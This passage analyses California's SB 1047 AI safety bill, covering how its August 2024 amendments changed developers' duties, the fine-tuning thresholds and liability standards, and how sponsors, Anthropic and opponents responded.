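Suppose a developer called Larkspur promises in its protocol to have outside biologists test its model, then skips the tests to meet a launch date. Breaking the promise would count against Larkspur, even though making it would count in its favor. A cautious lawyer might advise Larkspur to promise less next time, but then its protocol would look weak compared with its rivals'. The June draft would have had the Frontier Model Division propose jury instructions on whether a developer had complied with its own protocol. The 3 July amendments removed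 that question, and the August amendments restored it as a factor for the court to consider.

If Larkspur's rivals all tested for biological risks and it did not, the Attorney General would have had a strong case. If none of them did, Larkspur could have called its protocol "comparable," but that would not have settled the matter. American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes, so voluntary standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework can carry legal weight even if few companies follow them. In the classic example, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry had not adopted them.

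The comparison would have been difficult. Only a few companies could afford to train covered models, and the one with the most powerful model might have had no real peers. The Attorney General could have demanded every developer's full protocol, but a company defending itself would at first have had only its rivals' redacted versions.

### Which other changes made the bill stricter?

The table compares the July text with the enrolled bill from the California Legislature.

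| Subject | July text | Enrolled bill | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between model and harm | Harm "caused or enabled" by the model | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by it | Looser |
| Cyberattacks that count as critical harm | The model gives precise instructions | The model gives precise instructions or conducts the attack | Stricter |
| Exception for public information | Information accessible to the public | Information an ordinary person can reasonably access | Stricter |
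| Uses banned if the risk is unreasonable | Commercial or public use | Any use except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance | Stricter |
| Specific tests | In the protocol, before training | On record before release | Looser |
| Records of tests and results | No set period for keeping them | Kept while the model is publicly available, plus five years | Stricter |
| Protocol | Full copy to the Division | Redacted copy published, full copy to the Attorney General on request | Stricter on publicity |
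| Changes to the protocol | Sent to the Division within 10 business days | Published within 30 days, if material | Looser |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2028 | Every year from 2026, with a redacted report published | Stricter |
| Federal contracts | No exemption | Exempt where the duties strictly conflict with a contract | Looser |

The bill did not define "materially." Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer did not materially enable the harm. By the same reasoning, Larkspur would not have been responsible if an attacker had only used its model to tidy up an email, but it might have been if the model had solved a technical problem that was holding up the attack. Calvin said ordinary tort law already made this distinction. The July text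 could have been read more broadly, though, since almost any help "enables" something.

The narrower exception for public information worked against developers. Under the July text, Larkspur could have argued that its model only repeated what was already in scientific journals. Calvin wrote that the new wording would rule out this argument if a model helped someone release a bioweapon by giving an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. The text is a little less clear, because the exception concerned access rather than understanding, and ordinary people can often download papers they can't understand. But the synthesis itself would not have been available elsewhere, which supports Calvin's reading.

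The wider ban on use may have been the most important of the stricter changes. Under the July text, Larkspur could have argued that keeping a dangerous model inside the company and using it only for its own research was neither commercial nor public use. The enrolled bill ruled out that argument. A model that can act on its own or be stolen may do damage even if it is never released. The amendments also fixed a problem with the duty to assess a model. The July text required the assessment before any use, which, taken literally, included the use needed to carry it out.

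The July version of the bill would have required a developer to decide before training which tests to run and which results would be good enough. Scientists sometimes register their methods before an experiment for the same reason, so that they cannot change their criteria after seeing the data. The amendments weakened this safeguard. Calvin defended the change much as Anthropic did, arguing that a developer may not be able to specify every test in advance. Under the enrolled bill, the protocol still had to identify a testing procedure before training, but Larkspur could have chosen the particular tests and the passing marks after seeing how its model behaved. It would then have had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, though only "as and when reasonably possible," and it would not have had to publish the results.

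By contrast, a developer had to publish its protocol before it began training, so the public could have read Larkspur's plan, except for the redacted parts, before the model existed.

The amendments would have required audits to start in 2026 instead of 2028, the date the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed in June. This was one of the few changes that would have cost developers more. Calvin's overview of the amendments describes the new rules for auditors but leaves out the earlier start.

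### The $10 million floor for fine-tuning

The August amendments excused companies whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less, even if they used the 3×10^25 operations that would have made them developers under the July text. This might have made little difference at first, because at the price Larkspur paid to train its model ($150 million for 2×10^26 operations), 3×10^25 operations cost $22.5 million. But if computing became cheaper and 3×10^25 operations cost $4 million, a small company called Wren could download Larkspur's model and fine-tune it with that many operations without becoming a developer under the enrolled bill. The July text would have made Wren a developer, with its own protocol, tests and yearly audits. At the new price, Wren could use up to 7.5×10^25 operations without spending more than $10 million.

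A covered model would stay covered if computing prices later fell, because the bill calculated its cost at the prices in force when training began. Falling prices would have let people make larger and larger changes to older covered models without becoming developers under the bill.

Fine-tuning a model would have made a company a developer only if the company's own spending crossed the threshold. If one company spent $8 million fine-tuning a model and another spent $5 million fine-tuning the result, neither would have been a developer. Calvin explained that people who download an open model may not know how much others have already spent on it. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting up one large project to avoid the law.

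### Did cheaply fine-tuned copies escape the bill?

The drafters also added the $10 million condition to the definition of a covered model derivative, which seems to have had an unintended effect. In the July version, a fine-tuned copy that fell short of the threshold for a new covered model was a derivative, but in the enrolled bill it was one only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The next table shows the result of reading the definition literally.

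| Computing power used for fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3×10^25 operations | Neither | Covered model derivative |
| Above 3×10^25 operations | Neither | New covered model |

Wren's copy would fall in the left-hand column as a derivative, and so would nearly every fine-tuned model that hobbyists, universities and start-ups produce. This classification matters because removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. If the copies were not derivatives, Larkspur could argue that its duty to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm did not cover them.

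There are several ways around the literal reading. A copy "combined with other software" was a derivative regardless of cost, which would include a fine-tuned chatbot with a search tool, though perhaps not a bare set of weights posted online. The Attorney General could also have argued that a fine-tuned copy was itself a covered model, because the original training had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. But that argument would also make an unmodified copy a covered model, and the bill classed unmodified copies as derivatives.

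Other parts of the bill dealt with the same danger without relying on the definition. Larkspur had to explain in its protocol how its tests assessed "post-training modifications," which included fine-tuning no matter how little it cost. Critical harm also included harm that the original model had materially enabled, and releasing a model that someone could cheaply make dangerous might have counted as materially enabling harm.

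The best reason to reject the literal reading is that it would have let Larkspur spend $50,000 fine-tuning its own dangerous model, release only the new version, and claim that the ban on release did not apply. The legislature cannot have wanted that, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes. Calvin also presented the floor as relief for people who fine-tuned models, not for the original developers. A court would probably have treated cheaply fine-tuned versions as derivatives, but the bill's literal wording would have supported Larkspur's claim.

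### The floor amendments of 22 August

The Assembly did not correct this definition when it amended the bill again on 22 August. The printed versions on CalMatters show that every change to developers' duties was already in the 19 August text. The floor amendments changed only the rules for members of the Board of Frontier Models. The 19 August text had dropped the seat that the July text reserved for an academic and let the Speaker of the Assembly choose any two members. The floor amendments required both of the Speaker's choices to be academics with expertise in AI, and added the Board's independence rules and term limit. These changes would have affected developers only indirectly, through the people who approved the state's rules and guidance.

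## What did the sponsors and Anthropic make of the amended bill?

All three sponsors continued to support SB 1047 after the August amendments, and none publicly called any change a loss. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm, but did not ask him to sign it.

### What the sponsors welcomed and what they accepted

The fullest account from a sponsor is Calvin's overview for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. He defended some changes by saying what the bill would now do better, and others by saying who had complained. He did not sort the changes himself, so the last column of the table is inferred from how he explained each one.

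| Change | Calvin's explanation | Likely attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Board of Frontier Models | Adds expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety | Welcomed |
| Binding rules for auditors | Protect the integrity and independence of audits | Welcomed |
| Narrower exception for public information | Keeps expert synthesis of obscure research within the bill | Welcomed |
| Published protocols and audit reports | Needed once the Division was gone | Welcomed as a substitute |
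| $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Protects open-source developers | Welcomed, at least as a way to win them over |
| Reasonable care | Nobody can foresee every harm, and courts know the standard | Accepted, but defended on its merits |
| Limits on penalties before harm | Stakeholders worried about premature enforcement | Accepted |
| No Frontier Model Division | Stakeholders worried about overhead | Accepted |
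| No uniform pricing | Companies warned of unintended consequences | Accepted |

Calvin was also trying to get the bill through the Assembly, so he had good reason to present concessions as improvements. He came closest to admitting a drawback when he described the Division's duties as "scaled down." Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, told Pluribus News that the bill "as it stands today" would drive safety and innovation. He did not say whether the July text would have done more for safety.

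Encode Justice used the amendments to defend the bill. In the week after the hearing, Gandhi, its vice president for political affairs, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* to nine House Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, who had come out against the bill. They had argued that the science of AI testing was too young for such a law. Gandhi answered that the bill "simply requires" developers to take reasonable care. On open source, Gandhi pointed to the new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

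Gandhi also called for action "before the harms have occurred," without mentioning that the amendments had just removed the main penalty for most breaches that had not yet hurt anyone. The bill still required precautions in advance, so the letter was not wrong, but it gave readers no indication that the sponsors had given up anything.

Economic Security California Action had the most reason to be disappointed. It cared mainly about CalCompute and the pricing rules, and the amendments reduced CalCompute to a plan and deleted the pricing rules. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which drew on anonymous supporters of the bill, CalCompute was the group's idea, and someone apparently made a deal to combine its wishes with those of the AI safety groups.

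Economic Security California Action's public statement on the Assembly vote, *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), mentions none of this. In it, the group's director, Teri Olle, praised the bill because it "democratizes access to AI development through CalCompute." That description fits the July text better than the amended one, though Olle may have thought a plan was better than nothing. The omission is poor evidence that the group was content, since a sponsor has little to gain from listing its losses on the day a bill passes.

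In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, the other sponsors' comments that day did not mention a particular amendment either. Calvin credited months of engagement with industry, academics and open-source developers, and Gandhi called the bill "a critical step."

### Was the weaker bill still worth passing?

Marcus, the cognitive scientist, was outside the coalition and could be blunter. He wrote that the day of the hearing "broke my heart" and quoted a list by the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz of what the bill had lost. Both overlooked the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions.

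Marcus still wanted the bill to pass, partly for deterrence. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that the bill mostly clarified liability that already existed, and that tort law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them. The August amendments barely affected this argument. Its weakness is that a company able to spend $100 million on a model presumably has lawyers who know about negligence liability, though a statute might still have informed the engineers and managers who make the decisions.

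Marcus also valued the bill's whistleblower protections, although the amendments had greatly reduced the penalty for retaliating against whistleblowers. His last reason was political. He thought that if the bill failed, people would conclude that "Big Tech always wins" and stop trying. If it passed and California's AI industry carried on as before, opponents of the next bill would find it harder to claim that it would ruin the industry. He may well be right, but the same argument would justify passing almost any AI bill, however weak.

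Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more satisfied. In *Guide to SB 1047*, he called some of the changes clear improvements and others compromises that made the bill do less in order to answer objections. He concluded that it was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get." His case rested mainly on transparency. He argued that outsiders could read a developer's protocol, point out its flaws and embarrass the company into doing better. If that failed and the danger was serious enough, the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

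Both halves of that mechanism come largely from the August amendments, which added the duty to publish and made injunctions available earlier. That gave people who cared most about public scrutiny and early court orders reason to prefer the amended bill in those respects, but the old bill had more to offer those who cared most about penalties or an expert regulator. Mowshowitz did expect somewhat more openness than the bill required, since developers had to keep their test results but did not have to publish them.

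He also argued that if a catastrophe came first, legislators would write a far harsher law in a hurry. On this view, opponents who disliked regulation should have accepted the compromise.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop its systems safely, reached a similar verdict. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they told Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 22 August that they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, without saying which. They still urged passage. They liked the published protocols, the protection for employees who warned the Attorney General, and the possible consequences for a company that misled the public, if this led to harm or an imminent threat. The August amendments had added the requirement of harm or an imminent threat, which they described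 without objecting.

In their letter, they mostly attacked OpenAI for opposing the bill. They contrasted its conduct with that of Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then reconsidered. They approved of Anthropic's approach, whatever they thought of the resulting changes.

Other groups were more critical. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, told Pluribus News that the group was still reviewing the amendments but found the bill's accountability measures "too performative" for the burden they imposed. Mock said the group "remained" concerned, so its objection probably predated the amendments. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* described the amended bill as having "a little less teeth." Two weeks later, in the release from Wiener's office, the AI pioneer Geoffrey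 Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" and praised SB 1047.

### Anthropic's letter of 21 August

On the day of the hearing, Anthropic said only that it would review the new wording when it became available, the Los Angeles Times reported. Six days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom, whereas a state policy manager had signed the company's July letter to Wicks.

Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new bill was "substantially improved" and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs," but added, "we are not certain of this." It expected compliance to be feasible for developers like itself, and said the amendments had greatly reduced its earlier fear that the bill would hinder innovation. It also saw a need for urgency, because its work with experts on biological and cyber threats suggested that serious misuse of AI could become possible in as little as one to three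 years, and it doubted that Congress would act in time.

Anthropic named three main benefits. The first was that the bill would require every covered developer to adopt a safety and security protocol and be honest with the public about it. Some companies still had no such policy, others were vague about theirs, and in Anthropic's view nothing stopped a company from making misleading claims about its tests. Anthropic saw "very little downside" to this part of the bill.

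It overstated how much freedom developers would have over a protocol's contents and how strong the bill's honesty rule was. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since it already had a protocol and a law would have made its less careful rivals take on the same burden. That does not make the argument wrong, and Anthropic said openly that it wanted the whole industry to adopt its approach.

The second benefit was deterrence, the core of Anthropic's July proposal. The quality of a protocol would affect the developer's liability, so a company that worried about lawsuits would have reason to write a protocol that worked.

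The third was that the bill would push companies to invest in the science of reducing AI risk. In July, Anthropic had argued that this science was too immature for detailed rules. In August it held to that view but added that if nobody yet knows the best precautions, giving companies a reason to look for them is even more useful.

Anthropic's first remaining concern was that the Government Operations Agency might use audits to bring back some of the early enforcement that the amendments had removed. Developers could reject both the agency's guidance and an auditor's recommendations, but the agency would write the rules for auditors, who would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care.

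Suppose the agency's guidance recommends that outside biologists test every covered model, and its audit rules require auditors to record whether developers have followed the guidance. Larkspur, the imaginary developer, could still legally reject the advice, but that would be hard in practice. Its auditor would note the omission, Larkspur would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report, and the Attorney General could cite the report when asking a court for an injunction.

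Anthropic's "best understanding" was that the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, though the ambiguous wording worried it. California might get clear standards and competent auditors if the agency did the job well. Otherwise, auditors might spend their time on matters that had little to do with safety.

Anthropic's second concern was that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, though it considered this power much narrower than the old power to seek large penalties. It then listed requests that the legislature had refused, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents. It thought all these burdens were "likely to be manageable" if state officials exercised their powers with restraint and did not use the bill for unrelated purposes.

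In the letter, Anthropic was also somewhat critical of the sponsors. It argued that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to regulate catastrophic risk, and that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated this issue until very late in the process."

### Why the letter was not an endorsement

Anthropic never wrote that it supported the bill or that Newsom should sign it. It said it was setting out the pros and cons to help inform his decision, and it gave general advice on AI regulation meant to be useful whether or not SB 1047 became law. McKay, in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*, quotes Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, as saying that the letter "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits."

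This was consistent with the July letter, in which Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature made all the changes it proposed. The legislature made some of them, so the condition was not met. Anthropic's position had still changed considerably in four weeks, from saying plainly that it did not support the bill to judging that the bill was probably worth having. The company credited the amendments for this change, which makes it the clearest case of an organization that the August compromise brought closer to supporting the bill.

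Accounts of Anthropic's letter differed on whether the company supported the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* begins by saying that the company had announced its support. Astral Codex Ten likewise wrote that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support." Fortune (2024) more accurately reported that the company declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. The sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, were also careful. Their *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) leaves Anthropic out of its long list of coalition members and says separately that the company believed the bill was "good on balance."

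The distinction mattered because Newsom could have quoted the letter's sentence about benefits to justify signing the bill, or the sentence after it to justify a veto. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed another of Wiener's AI safety bills, SB 53, outright, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster.

### Who else backed the bill after 15 August?

Several prominent endorsements came after the amendments, but the amendments may not have prompted them. The Assembly voted on 28 August and Newsom had until 30 September to decide, so supporters had the most reason to speak up in those weeks regardless of what was in the bill. Their stated reasons are better evidence than the timing, and mostly concern the danger from AI, not the changes to the bill.

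Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok chatbot, announced his support for the bill on 26 August. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes his post, in which he called it "a tough call" and said he had favored regulating AI for more than 20 years, as with any technology that might endanger the public. He did not mention the amendments, though they may have been among the things he had in mind when he wrote "all things considered." Wiener, who said that he and Musk were not fans of each other, told KQED that Musk's position was "very consistent with his long history." Astral Codex Ten guessed that Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, deserved much of the credit for Musk's support.

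On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon help people obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They thought companies could feasibly test for such dangers and "implement reasonable safeguards." The passages Axios quotes do not mention the amendments, and the July text already required tests and safeguards. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. Hinton also signed, but the Los Angeles Times had already listed him as a supporter of the bill the day after the committee's vote.

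A group of academics including Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had endorsed the bill a week earlier. According to Axios, they admitted that it did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward." They were judging the final bill, but their endorsement is not evidence that they would have rejected the July text.

By the time of the veto, the sponsors also had the support of several unions and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. The best-known union was SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors. Astral Codex Ten read the union's letter to Newsom as mainly a protest against AI that copies actors' voices and takes their jobs, although a later open letter was more concerned with catastrophic risk. The August amendments did not address voices or jobs, so they are unlikely to have won over actors worried about those issues.

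## Why did most opponents stay opposed?

Most of SB 1047's opponents kept their position after the August amendments, and some prominent critics joined them. Nancy Pelosi, the former U.S. House Speaker, came out against the bill on 16 August, the day after the committee vote, and OpenAI did so five days later. Some objections concerned wording that the legislature had changed or could still have changed. Others would have applied to any draft, because the critics thought that Congress, not the states, should regulate advanced AI, or that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves.

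### Did anyone drop their opposition?

No organization appears to have formally withdrawn its opposition or moved to neutral after 15 August. Anthropic's position changed most, but it had never asked legislators to reject the bill.

The business coalition's position barely changed. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) of 23 August conceded that the amendments had "touched on certain concerns," such as the perjury penalty, but said "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Two weeks later, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of itself and 13 other groups. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the amendments "window dressing," according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. After the veto, Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's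 AI bill* (2024) named Google and Mozilla as opponents, though a news report is weaker evidence of a formal position than a letter.

| Critic | Before the amendments | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce coalition | Opposed | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Asked for a veto |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Still an opponent, according to Roll Call |
| Meta | Had concerns | Declined to discuss the amendments with the Los Angeles Times |
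| Mozilla | Asked for changes | An opponent, according to Roll Call |
| OpenAI | In contact with Wiener's staff | Opposed |

Wiener may not have expected to win these critics over. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, he said he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, given the state's budget deficit.

### Should Congress decide instead?

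On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California told Newsom they would support a veto if the Assembly passed the bill "in its current form," Pluribus News reported. They wrote before the committee voted, so they were objecting to the July text. Four days later, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas about the amended bill. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House science committee.

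Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited the amendments with adding "flexibility and clarity" and welcomed the new public reporting requirements. They also supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. But they still urged the legislature to reject the bill, partly because they thought the federal government should handle the issue. They had defended California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions when others wanted Congress to override them, but they thought AI was different because it crossed national borders, and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries and verify compliance.

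OpenAI (2024) based its opposition almost entirely on this argument. It wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and federal agencies had the expertise to manage them. It argued that states would spread that expertise too thin if they competed with those agencies for the few available specialists. OpenAI wanted states to concentrate on narrower problems, such as biased hiring and deepfakes, and on helping build data centers and power plants.

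In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, Pelosi (2024) called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and pointed to the work of a bipartisan House task force on AI. She otherwise relied mainly on Lofgren and Fei-Fei Li. Politico had suggested that she had another motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections."

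The amendments could not answer the objection that AI safety should be regulated federally. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have competed for specialists, but this also left the Attorney General without the division's advice and so strengthened OpenAI's argument about expertise.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill." This is nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's role and the Board of Frontier Models, it objected to a state being in charge of them, not to what they would do. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. He said that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law.

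On national security, Wiener cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs. Their support shows that some national security experts were comfortable with a state law, but not that California had the expertise to enforce one.

Gandhi, replying to the House members on behalf of Encode Justice, pointed out that Congress could override SB 1047 at any time by passing its own law. This is a strong answer to the claim that California was taking over a federal responsibility, but a weaker one to the worry about a patchwork of state laws, because companies would have to comply with each one until Congress acted.

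The federal bills that OpenAI cited were no substitute for SB 1047. OpenAI described one as giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another as widening access to research resources, and a third as supporting AI education. It mentioned no requirement to test models for catastrophic risks. The LessWrong post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged OpenAI to say whether it would support the same law at the federal level. The post also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark asking Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter, to list the specific rules he wanted.

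After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly challenged Pelosi and the House members who had opposed the bill to pursue nationally the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

The Chamber's coalition was less consistent than OpenAI. It told Newsom that these were "global issues warranting federal solutions," but in the same letter it offered to support a California executive order or bill the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards. Such an offer is easy to make when the immediate aim is a veto, but it means the coalition did not rule out every state law.

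### Should the law target models or misuse?

In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight groups, including Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, accepted that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments in good faith. But they thought the bill's basic flaw remained, because it "regulates model development instead of misuse." Andrew Ng likewise told KQED that lawmakers should address harmful applications of AI, not the technology.

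Opponents argued that a powerful model has so many uses that its developer cannot foresee what every user will try. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, wrote that adaptability was the whole purpose of these models. By this argument, a developer that had to anticipate every misuse could not safely release an adaptable model. The California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to imagine requiring an engine designer to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine, then holding the designer "automatically liable" for any harm.

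That comparison describes liability without fault, which the amended bill did not impose. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer broke one of its duties, most of which required only reasonable care. Still, the engine example raises a fair question about how much a developer must foresee, which the bill left largely to the courts.

Lofgren and Eshoo suggested controlling the physical tools needed to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as another way to prevent attacks. This is a serious alternative, since nobody can make these weapons from instructions alone. It would do much less against cyberattacks, though, because an attacker may need little more than a computer. Laws that punish misuse also might not deter someone who is willing to kill thousands of people.

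Wiener mainly replied that every large AI lab had already promised to perform the tests the bill required, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Those promises applied to the models themselves, before anyone misused them. The Chamber's coalition praised the White House's voluntary commitments, which many of its members had supported, so it was willing to accept some precautions for the models themselves. For those members, the dispute was largely about whether the precautions should be compulsory.

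No amendment short of replacing the bill would have satisfied someone who wanted the law to deal only with misuse. The same objection would have applied to a federal law with the same duties, so it is hard to reconcile with the argument that Congress should regulate these models.

### Would developers stop releasing open models?

Lofgren had explained the concern about open models in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She argued that small companies could use many advanced models only because larger companies released them. If the original developer became liable for what strangers did with a model, its "natural response" would be to stop releasing models. Lofgren also cited a July report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open models for now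 and not restrict them.

The California Chamber of Commerce gave a harder case, in which someone fine-tunes an open model on data about biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer never used. The *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) warned on 22 August that developers might be unable to comply because open models keep changing. Ng thought the bill would make AI less safe because researchers would have fewer advanced models to study. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, said its concerns from May remained, starting with the burden on open-source development.

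Gandhi answered that another company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would become responsible for its safety. But this did not address the Chamber's example, because teaching a model about weapons or removing its safeguards might cost far less than $10 million, and the original developer would then still have been responsible for the risk.

The amendments did help that developer in other ways. They softened the legal standard, and the new words "materially enabled" would have let the developer argue that the dangerous knowledge came from the stranger's data rather than from its model.

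Lofgren and Eshoo also doubted that a California law could keep dangerous models out of the state, since Californians could download a model released elsewhere. The bill did leave this gap for developers with no business in California, but it mattered less for the largest American companies because the bill covered anyone who did business there.

A further amendment excusing developers from all responsibility for strangers' changes could have met the open-source objection. Meta could then have released its models with much less fear of being sued. But the exemption would also have covered developers whose safeguards anyone could remove in an afternoon, and the sponsors could hardly have accepted that.

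### Was the science of testing ready?

In their 19 August letter, Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge." They wrote that the standards and tests needed to apply the bill were underdeveloped and that researchers disagreed even about definitions. SIIA and CTA said the bill assumed that standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse, when there were none.

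Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, gives an example. In 2023, researchers found a way to generate strings of apparent gibberish that bypassed the safeguards of several companies' AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2. Encina reasoned that if such strings could defeat a developer's precautions, the developer might be unable to affirm that no unreasonable risk remained.

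This argument was stronger against "reasonable assurance" than against "reasonable care", the standard that replaced it. The amendments also let developers choose specific tests after training, and the Chamber's coalition listed "the timing of training" among the concerns the amendments had touched on.

But the coalition then asked whether a developer could ever reasonably proceed if it could not rule out a catastrophe entirely. The enrolled bill allowed this, since it banned release only when the risk was unreasonable. The coalition was right, though, that nobody could say how small a chance of mass death a court would accept.

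Gandhi replied that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and that many leading labs had already agreed to do such testing. Gandhi also corrected the claim that developers would have to follow guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, that did not yet exist. Developers only had to consider the guidance, and NIST had published some in July. The Chamber's coalition cited draft guidance from the same month as proof that the federal government was acting. Opponents therefore cited both the lack of federal standards and progress in writing them. Both can be true while guidance is still in draft, but the progress weakens the case for waiting indefinitely.

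The House members also thought the bill addressed the wrong dangers. In their 15 August letter, they called it "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks," Roll Call reported. California was considering more than 30 other AI bills, and Lofgren thought those on deepfakes and election advertising had "a firmer evidentiary basis," according to Platformer (2024). Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who had worked on social media regulation, told Pluribus News that companies would not change their behavior unless the law held them accountable for the harm they were already doing.

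R Street's coalition went further and called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical." It quoted research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so do not threaten humanity's existence. That finding was largely irrelevant, because a person could misuse a model even if it could not learn on its own. Gandhi accepted that deepfakes needed regulation but saw no need to choose between present and future harms. As evidence that the larger risks were not merely hypothetical, Gandhi cited a study in which researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with basic web-hacking abilities.

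The amendments went further toward meeting this objection than any of the other main ones. Another draft might have gone further still by delaying some duties until federal standards were ready. Lofgren and Eshoo objected to passing such a restrictive law "at this time," which did not rule out one later.

### What could another draft have fixed?

Opponents also raised narrower problems that had little to do with whether California should regulate AI models at all.

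R Street's coalition complained that the $100 million threshold depended on "average market prices" for cloud computing, although large customers negotiate individual prices. This could have decided whether the bill applied to a model close to the threshold. The legislature could have specified a published price index or the developer's actual spending instead. The coalition also regretted that the August amendments had reduced CalCompute to a study. More money in the state budget could have resolved that complaint.

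The Chamber's coalition objected that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer intended to use their machines for a covered model. The legislature could have deleted that rule, as Anthropic had asked. The coalition also said that "critical harm" included automated phishing campaigns, though an ordinary phishing campaign would have fallen far short of the bill's threshold. The legislature could have resolved this objection by adding a sentence that excluded lesser fraud.

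The coalition also wanted the bill to define covered models by what they could do, because a cheap, efficient model might be more dangerous than an expensive one. This is a fair criticism of the thresholds, but the suggestion was harder to adopt because it would need reliable tests for dangerous abilities, which other opponents said did not exist.

### Would companies leave California?

Lofgren warned in her first letter that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California." She pointed out that Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. OpenAI quoted the warning and added that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave too.

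Encina Advisors concluded on 12 August, three days before the committee vote, that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or move. The study shows that the state had a lot to lose, since start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in AI funding in 2023, more than half the world total. But it does not estimate how many companies would leave or explain how moving would free them from the bill.

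Some of its figures are also misleading. It counts 111,259 workers and $1.86 billion in state income tax from an industry category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic but also covers most research in engineering and the physical and life sciences. The study also says that capital gains tax revenue rose 32 percent over ten years, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion. The correct increase is about 132 percent, and Encina did not calculate how much of it came from AI.

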